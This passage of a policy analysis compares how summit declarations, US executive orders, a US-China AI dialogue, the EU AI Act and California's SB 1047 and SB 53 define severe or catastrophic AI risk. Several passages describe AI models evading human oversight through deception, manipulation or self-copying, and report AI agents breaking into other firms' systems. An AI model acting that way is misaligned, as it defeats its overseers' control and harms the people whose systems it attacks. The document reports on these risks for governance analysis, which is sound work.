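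The declaration is meant to prevent this, though. It asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and creates no rules. It also cites poor understanding of the models as a reason to study them, a fairly modest conclusion. The objection would be much stronger against a treaty.

Other critics complained that the summit neglected people AI was already harming. Shortly before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, charities and campaigners told Sunak in a letter that it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The declaration partly addresses their concern by naming housing, employment and justice among the areas where AI poses significant risks.

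The Bletchley Declaration lists everyday harms such as bias among the problems AI poses, but its two-point agenda for future work covers only "frontier AI risk". The agenda leaves out, for example, a loan applicant whom a biased system turns down. The critics seem to me too kind to the text if they accept that list as a commitment.

### What Seoul meant by "severe" and "intolerable"

The leaders who met in Seoul on 21 May 2024 described safety as one of three "interrelated goals", along with innovation and inclusivity, but named no grave harm. The next day, ministers began with "the full spectrum of AI risks", a phrase close to the one Harris had used in London, and then gave two examples of risks they called "severe".

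In the first, a model gives meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. In the second, a model evades human oversight, which it might do by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. This describes loss of control in much more detail than Bletchley's clause about alignment, but the text contains neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". Measuring concern about extreme risk by counting those two words would therefore miss that ministers had become more specific, and would wrongly suggest that they had become less worried.

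The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable precautions, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. They did not put a number on "severe". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as the summit's concluding achievement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* reported that China had not joined. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

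The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments use "severe" for the kind of risk and "intolerable" for the point at which a company must act on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before it deploys the model and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and gives examples.
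3. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting it from theft.
4. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If nothing can bring the risk down far enough, it does not develop or deploy the model.

If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the risk would be severe from the start but not necessarily intolerable. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, block attempts to get round the refusals and limit who has access. If the remaining risk is below the company's threshold, it may release the model. Otherwise, it has promised to stop. The threshold can be a capability, an estimate of risk or something else, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

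That last promise is the strongest in the six texts because it is the only one that might require anyone to give something up. But each company sets its own limit. Governments and other "trusted actors" advise on it, but no regulator approves it, and the company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, including the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, although China's government did not sign the ministers' statement. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 organisations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, assessed twelve of the frameworks they published and found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would still score only 54%, compared with a median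 of about 18%. The commitments got companies to write policies, which is more than the declarations achieved, but they largely left each company to decide what "intolerable" meant.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

France called its summit in February 2025 an "Action" summit and co-chaired it with India. The summit statement's priorities were wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The word "safety" appears four times, twice in a sentence that praises the earlier summits, once in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and once in a list of topics for "global reflection" that also includes gender equality and intellectual property.

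The statement mentions risk once, when its signatories promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to "information integrity", roughly the risks of spreading false or manipulated information. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it omits the proposals on severe-risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. It notes that companies made voluntary commitments in Seoul but doesn't discuss whether they had kept them.

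Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January and quoted Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complaining that it said "absolutely nothing" about the global security risks of superintelligent AI. The text that the Council of the EU circulated to member states on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same paragraph on safety as the final version. American and British objections in the last few days therefore did not lead to the removal of any safety wording. The main late change to the governance section was to replace a claim that participants had worked on "mapping" the field with a blander reference to discussions elsewhere.

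India, China and more than 50 other countries signed the statement. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the United States and Britain did not, and that risk was a side issue at the summit. A British government spokesperson said the statement offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States seems to have issued no separate explanation. The closest to one is Vance's speech that day against excessive regulation.

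Britain's reason for not signing the Paris statement fits the text fairly well. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. The organisers described this as the practice of earlier summits, but the Bletchley Declaration had still covered biotechnology and cybersecurity. On governance, the Paris statement mostly refers to work at the UN and elsewhere.

The American reason for not signing has to be inferred. Vance objected to governments policing misinformation, and the only risk the signatories promised to keep working on was the risk to "information integrity". The statement also endorses a UN dialogue on AI governance and refers to environmental sustainability and gender equality, none of which the Trump administration was keen to support. Any of these might have been enough. Neither refusal shows opposition to AI safety, since Britain said it wanted more on security than the statement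 offered, and the statement contained very little safety language for the United States to reject.

### "Safety" disappears in New Delhi

A year later both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as did China, Russia and Iran. The declaration contains none of the words "safety", "safe", "risk" or "frontier". The closest it comes is a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", which recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and says that deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. It doesn't specify any threat this security should guard against.

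The New Delhi declaration also makes few firm commitments. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The signatories repeatedly "take note" of a charter, a platform or a playbook, and in UN usage "takes note" signals neither approval nor disapproval. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) said the declaration stopped short of concrete commitments, and Fortune (2026) found the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that companies made their own voluntary promises at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The word "frontier" therefore remained in use outside the text that governments signed.

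It is harder to establish who took "safety" out. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already lacks the word, so any removal happened before the leaders met. We can't tell from the draft who asked for the revisions or whether the first version contained the word. India may have left safety out because it wanted a summit about development. Officials may also have expected the United States to object.

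Comparing the New Delhi text with the Paris one gives some support to the second explanation. The New Delhi text drops the references to the UN, human rights and gender equality, and adds respect for "national sovereignty" and praise for "industry-led voluntary measures". These changes suit the Trump administration, but they would also suit China and many other governments, so they don't show who wrote them.

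Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. Britain had rejected the Paris statement as too vague on governance and national security, and the New Delhi declaration is vaguer on both. Perhaps British officials saw less harm in a text that barely addressed governance. They may also have given more weight to relations with India and the United States than their stated reason for rejecting the Paris statement suggested.

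Sources also differ on the number of signatories. The embassy's copy of the declaration lists 87 countries, while TRT World reported 86 and Global Government Forum 89. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists 91 countries and organisations, possibly because some joined late. By any of these counts, about three times as many countries signed the declaration as signed Bletchley's, though it commits them to much less.

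### The United States and China describe one agreement in two vocabularies

The most concrete government promise about AI risk in 2026 came from the US and China, outside the summit series. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation when they met in May. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials would hold the first US-China talks on AI under the Trump administration before Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that then, at meetings the weekend before the leaders met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel to handle incidents.

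ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts of the outcome published by the White House and China's State Council. In the White House version, the countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of SI, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". In the State Council version, they agreed on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for "AI incidents". The sentences otherwise match almost word for word, though the American version has the next exchange taking place "by" November and the Chinese version "in" November. This suggests that officials negotiated a common text and each side then put in its own term.

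On 26 September, China's foreign ministry responded to the White House's claim that both sides had adopted the new term. A spokesperson said that China respected "the U.S. formulation" and took the American position seriously, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson used "artificial intelligence" in the same statement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also used it when reporting the agreement that day. The reply let Beijing avoid a dispute over the American term without adopting it.

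The difference in vocabulary probably has little practical effect, because the new American name applies to AI of every kind, so both versions should cover the same systems. Trump's officials were already using the new name at the summit, though he formally ordered the change only on 29 September, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it. A reader who knows only the older meaning of superintelligence could still take "SI incidents" to mean emergencies with machines far more intelligent than people, and so think the channel is more dramatic and much narrower than it is.

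Neither version defines an incident, which is a more serious gap. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would be grave enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI system that breaks into a foreign hospital's network might qualify, whether it does so by mistake or at a criminal's direction. The two governments could easily disagree about either case while it was happening.

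The word "existential" is missing here too, although ChinaTechNews connected the talks with growing public fear of an existential threat from AI. Trump had dismissed such fears as a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, and Chinese officials and state-backed media had accused an American AI executive of fearmongering. With the phrase "risks and benefits", both governments could respond to these fears without endorsing them, as a larger group had done at Bletchley with the word "catastrophic".

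The November agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions is even less definite because there is no shared text to compare. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent announced it, and The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him using "SI" for the technology.

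In November 2024 the White House announced in writing that Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi's 2026 agreement on military AI covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. Human involvement could mean choosing each target, approving a list that a machine drew up, or merely being able to call off an attack. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* at the end of November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

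## What US executive orders said

A US president can choose the wording of an executive order and change it later without asking Congress, whereas governments at a summit have to agree on every word. Joe Biden signed one long order on AI in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 and later signed several shorter ones. Biden's order grouped weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and discrimination under the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Of those dangers, Trump's June 2026 order on the most capable models addresses only cyberattacks. In September 2026, he gave AI a new name.

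### Biden's "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Trump had used similar words in a December 2020 order on "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies, which said such AI should be "safe, secure, and resilient". Biden's order applied them to companies as well as agencies, and to many more kinds of harm.

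Biden's term for the models that most worried his officials was "dual-use foundation model". ("Dual-use" technology has both civilian and military uses.) Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and suits a wide range of purposes. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

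- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight by deception

This list is close to the one Anderljung and colleagues had published in July, but it omits their example of persuasive disinformation. The third item describes loss of control in different words. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, presumably because someone who stole the model might remove the safeguards.

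Biden added numerical reporting thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, but real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity and would take some weeks.

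The interim reporting rule did not quite match the definition. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if it turned out to be harmless, and a smaller model with dangerous abilities could meet the definition without triggering the rule.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Biden could require this under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

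Biden's order had a separate section on civil rights. In it, he asked the attorney general to report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail and predictive policing, and asked other departments for guidance on benefits, hiring and tenant screening. Critics of the Bletchley summit, whose future agenda covered only frontier risks, would have found much more to approve of here. Biden required companies to report to the government to address the dangers of the most capable models, but on discrimination he mostly told federal agencies to study the problem and explain how existing law applied.

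### From "safety" to "national security"

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He did so through Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and other actions and gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later, Order 14179 gave reasons and made it US policy to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed that policy.

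The only fault in AI systems that Order 14179 mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden's officials had used "bias" for problems such as a tenant-screening program that wrongly turned away black applicants, whereas Trump used it for systems that promote political views he opposed. In July 2025 he signed another order on the subject, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as a measure "to prevent woke AI in the Federal government".

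In December 2025, Trump described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order aimed mainly at state AI laws. He said Order 14179 had revoked Biden's order, although Order 14148 had already done so. "Paralyze" is a strong word for a reporting duty that applied only to the very largest training runs, and Biden's order did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

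Order 14179 also called for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan proposed nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up AI innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. It kept several of the dangers in Biden's order and described them as risks to national security, although Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris five months earlier. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that the former US AI Safety Institute, which had by then dropped "safety" from its name, lead federal experts in testing frontier models for these abilities. It also proposed that laboratories receiving federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

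Loss of control remained a less clear concern in the plan. The plan said that technologists often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and recommended research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems and on making them hard to trick. A researcher worried about AI deceiving its makers would want almost the same research, but the plan's stated reason for it was that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake. The research could serve both purposes, but an agency with a small budget might choose different projects depending on which it had in mind.

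The plan gave much less weight to the social harms that Biden had included. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. The plan still discussed workers and jobs, but mainly in connection with training and new opportunities, and it treated deepfakes as a problem for courts that need to know whether evidence is genuine.

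### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up only three pages. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks and of small operators of essential services, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The part on frontier models gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following procedure:

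1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard.
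4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the model's release to those partners, and the public may not get it until some time after that. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. For example, if a new model were unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs water pumps, the government and a few trusted firms could use it to find those flaws first. A clearinghouse that the order also creates could then check the flaws and help distribute repairs before criminals have an equally good tool.

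Every step for developers is optional. Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing new AI models, "including frontier models". That clause uses "frontier" in its ordinary sense, which is broader than the term "covered frontier model", where the only test is cyber ability. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous biological virus, or one that deceived its supervisors, would not qualify unless it also passed the cyber threshold.

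| | Dual-use foundation model (Biden, 2023) | Covered frontier model (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that count | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, and other serious risks to security, the economy or health | Cyberattacks |
| Who draws the line | Commerce Department | Director of the NSA |
| How | Ability, with training compute as an interim trigger for reports | A classified cyber benchmark |
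| What developers do | They must report training plans, security measures and test results | They may offer up to 30 days' access |
| Whether outsiders can tell if a model is covered | Roughly, from estimates of its training compute | Only if the government or the developer tells them |

The words "existential", "catastrophic" and "safety" do not appear in Order 14409. "Risk" appears once, in "insider-risk", meaning the chance that someone with access on the government's side leaks or misuses a company's model. Trump wrote instead that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector", meaning a new way for attackers to get into a system.

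Order 14409 gives the category "covered frontier model" a threshold, a responsible official and a procedure for early access. It provides none of these for biological weapons or loss of control, so a company that wanted to offer the government early access because of those risks would need some other arrangement. The cyber test does not prove that the administration had stopped worrying about other dangers, since the order is entirely about cybersecurity and the Action Plan had already recommended testing for weapons risks.

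Negotiation seems to have changed the length of the government's early access more than the definition. Lawfare, a website on national security law, found the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences. The signed version added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted, and it cut early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14.

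The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The Action Plan had recommended the policy a year earlier, so that description is a little generous, but the firm is right that the order was the first to set up the means of carrying it out. The classified benchmark and government review period would also be useful if the government later made testing compulsory. Trump's disclaimer stops officials from reading a power to require testing into this section, but Congress could still create one, or a later president could rewrite the order.

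### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had announced the new name at the UN a week earlier. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. More than 50,000 votes came in, 65% of them for "super". The order cites no other consultation.

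The duty applies only as far as the law permits. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term unless someone amends them. The order also takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the statute that defines AI. That definition covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which is broad enough to cover a program that recommends films. Biden's order and Order 14179 used the same definition.

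*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House's reason for the change, which is that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. That may be a reason to give frontier systems a grander name, but the order also applies the name to every other AI system.

Congress could still change the legal term. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to submit a proposed federal definition of Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to statutes that refer to AI. The deadline was therefore 28 November, but in early December it was not publicly clear whether he had met it. Wiley and Dickey both say he had to submit the text, which he could have done without publishing anything.

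Wiley expected the proposal to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In the speech, Kratsios talked about economic growth and scientific discovery, argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation, and mentioned American work on model testing and cybersecurity. These topics don't settle whether "super" should mean unusually capable, which is the main question for a definition. If it should, agencies would have to go back to calling most of what they now call SI "AI". Otherwise, Congress would be giving its existing definition a new name.

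Agencies began changing their language within days. NIST announced that it was updating its communications, and Giella found officials "mostly compliant" in early December, with some lapses. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a project to secure AI supply chains, describes it as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but later uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the twelve listed projects have "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

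The order does not bind states or Congress. The day after Trump signed it, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Trump has described people who still use the old term as "the enemy", but he told reporters on 4 December that the new one "might be too super" sometimes and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

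### The accord that company leaders signed the same day

On the day of the renaming, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a voluntary agreement with six of them. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Its title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", keeps "frontier" but omits "AI" and "safety". The agreement is separate from Order 14434, although Stanciuc's report treats the executives' signatures as part of the order.

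Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company adopts "robust internal controls" to track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Second, its own staff monitor those controls. Third, an independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, a committee of the company's board reviews the internal and external auditors' reports.

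*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the controls should monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment". The companies also promised to work to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

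In Order 14409 in June, Trump was concerned with how well a model could attack computers and with criminals who might use it to do so. The promise about hacking that the companies made in September addressed a different danger, that their models might attack computers on their own. Loss of control had thus returned to a text the US president signed, though the text covered only cyberattacks and didn't use the term.

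The accord has very little enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee it. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but *Read the deal*, by Rugaber and colleagues, reports that earlier the same day Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that agreement on legislation was "elusive". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm.

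Companies had made a firmer promise in Seoul two years earlier, to stop if they could not keep severe risks below their own thresholds. None of the accord's four steps, as reported, includes a point at which anyone must stop. The accord does add an outside auditor, whereas in Seoul the companies mostly judged themselves. But if a company writes the standard for whether its controls are working, the auditor can confirm only that the company has followed its own rules.

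### Does the new name take a word away from critics?

Most early coverage treated the renaming as publicity. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which described it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". On this reading, the order changes only the technology's official name. The legal definition stays the same, the order neither adds nor removes duties for any AI system, and the next president can drop the name as easily as Trump adopted it.

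On the other reading, critics lose their short name for the particular systems they fear, a problem that Trump's UN speech had already raised. The industry usually writes the older, narrower term as one lower-case word, while Trump's is two capitalised words. A careful reader can see the difference, but the terms sound the same when spoken in a congressional hearing.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, came close to this second view, objecting to Trump's usage partly by insisting on the older one. He guaranteed that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence unless it meant a frontier model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

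So far, critics can still use the word "superintelligence" in its usual sense. The week Trump again praised "super intelligence" as the more accurate name, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had recently warned that humanity could hardly keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Giella reported both statements in an article about the government's new usage, after explaining what the term normally means. Having to explain it each time is a drawback, but a fairly small one for a senator or a company executive.

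The problem is worse for people who work inside the executive branch. A NIST scientist who wants to write about systems far beyond human ability can no longer call them "superintelligence" without confusing readers of the agency's other publications. Readers would probably take "advanced SI" to mean the next generation of chatbots. The scientist could describe the ability instead, as the accord does with unintended hacking, which might well be clearer. But a description would be harder to fit in the title of a report or a budget request, and harder to search for later.

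Trump's stated reasons are how the name sounds and what the technology promises. The timing that Politico pointed to is consistent with wanting to make AI more popular, but no public evidence shows that he meant to take the term away from critics. For now, the first reading is right about the law. The second would be much stronger if Congress enacted a broad definition, because "Super Intelligence" would then have a fixed legal meaning that includes ordinary software. A bill to ban superintelligence could still define the word for its own purposes, but its sponsors would have to keep explaining that they meant something narrower.

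## How enacted laws and official frameworks define large-scale harm

A law about large-scale harm from AI has to define that harm precisely enough for companies to know whether the law applies to them and for courts to decide whether they broke it. California, New York and Illinois set numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union describes the harm in general terms and uses training compute to identify the models that might cause it. China's national framework, which is not legally binding, discusses AI escaping human control more openly than any of these laws.

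### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rest of the definition. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the many products other companies build on it.

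The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. Uuk and colleagues point out that in finance, the term usually means the risk that connected failures bring down an entire financial system. The EU's definition doesn't require a collapse. A model used by millions of people could pose a systemic risk by treating one ethnic group unfairly on a very large scale, even if every institution involved kept working.

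Such a broad definition gives developers little idea whether their models are covered, so legislators added a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. Developers can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a bill that borrowed from the Act, lists grounds for adding them, such as test results, the size of the training data, or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that fall outside these numerical criteria.

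Recital 110 of the EU AI Act is an explanatory passage that has no legal force of its own but guides interpretation of the Act. Its examples of systemic risk include sudden harms, such as major accidents, and harms that build up, such as damage to democratic processes. It also cites dangers identified by "international approaches", repeating word for word the Bletchley Declaration's clause on loss of control, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Negotiators had reached agreement on the Act a month after the Bletchley summit.

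Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turned these duties into a procedure. Signing it is voluntary, because a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks:

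- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

For each risk, a signatory decides what level would be unacceptable and proceeds only if the model stays below that level. Companies made much the same promise in Seoul in 2024, but here a regulator can challenge their judgement.

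Discrimination appears in the recital but not among the four compulsory risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones they identify. The Act deals with most harms to rights through a separate category, "high-risk" systems, which is based on what a system is for, regardless of how much compute went into it. The category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Once those parts of the Act apply, providers will have to check their data, manage risks and let people oversee the system. A small program that wrongly denies one pensioner health cover, the first of Harris's four cases in London, could fall into this category, so European law can cover it without classifying it as an existential risk.

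### California's vetoed bill and "critical harm"

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 after heavy lobbying on both sides, used the term "critical harm". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the definition, which covers four kinds of harm that a model causes or makes materially easier:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
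- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime for a person
- other grave harms "of comparable severity"

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". Its last item would have let the state respond to a disaster that nobody had foreseen, but developers would have had to guess what such a disaster might be.

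SB 1047 applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, developers had to be able to shut the model down completely. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and from 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year. For a violation that caused death, injury or serious damage, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations.

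Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people used the system. He wrote that any law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

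Some evidence supports his point about specialised models. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Such a system falls far below 10^26 operations. His complaint about use resembles the reasoning behind the EU's high-risk category. But a state could reasonably want both kinds of rule, so the lack of one is a weak argument against the other.

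### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

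SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a risk has to pass five tests:

1. It is foreseeable and material.
2. A developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property.
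4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

If a model guides an amateur through making a virus that seriously injures 51 people, and the developer could have foreseen this, the law counts the risk as catastrophic. The law excludes cases where the model only repeated information that is publicly available in much the same form, such as in a textbook. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and falls in the value of shares, so a stock-market crash set off by AI traders would not count, however large.

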